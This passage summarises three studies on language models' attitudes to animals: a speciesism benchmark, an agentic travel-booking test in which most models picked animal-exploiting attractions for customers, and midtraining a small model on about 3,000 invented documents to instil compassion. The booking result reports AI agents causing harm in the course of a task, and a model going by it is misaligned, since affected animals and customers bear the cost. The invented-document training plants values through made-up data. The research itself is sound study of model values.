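Today's language models treat animals much as meat eaters do. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average the models recognised 86% as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong, and they condemned fur more often than meat. In a separate test, seven models showed no preference between saving a human and saving an equally intelligent chimpanzee, and five of them chose the chimpanzee when it was more intelligent. The question drew attention to intelligence, which may have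 produced the answer, but a rule of saving the more intelligent would put people at a disadvantage against a more intelligent AI. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested models acting for a customer. Choosing at random would have avoided attractions that exploit animals 65% of the time. Nine of the ten models avoided them only 19 to 40% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, matched chance. The harmful option was designed to match the customer's request most closely, so an obliging human agent might have done the same. Instructions describing a travel company that cares about people, animals and places raised the avoidance rate by an average of 48 percentage points. Training can also shift these attitudes, though perhaps not for long. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) trained a small model on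 about 3,000 invented documents that linked good AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, against 40% for a version trained on questions and answers, and it also became more compassionate toward people. Its advantage over that version disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.
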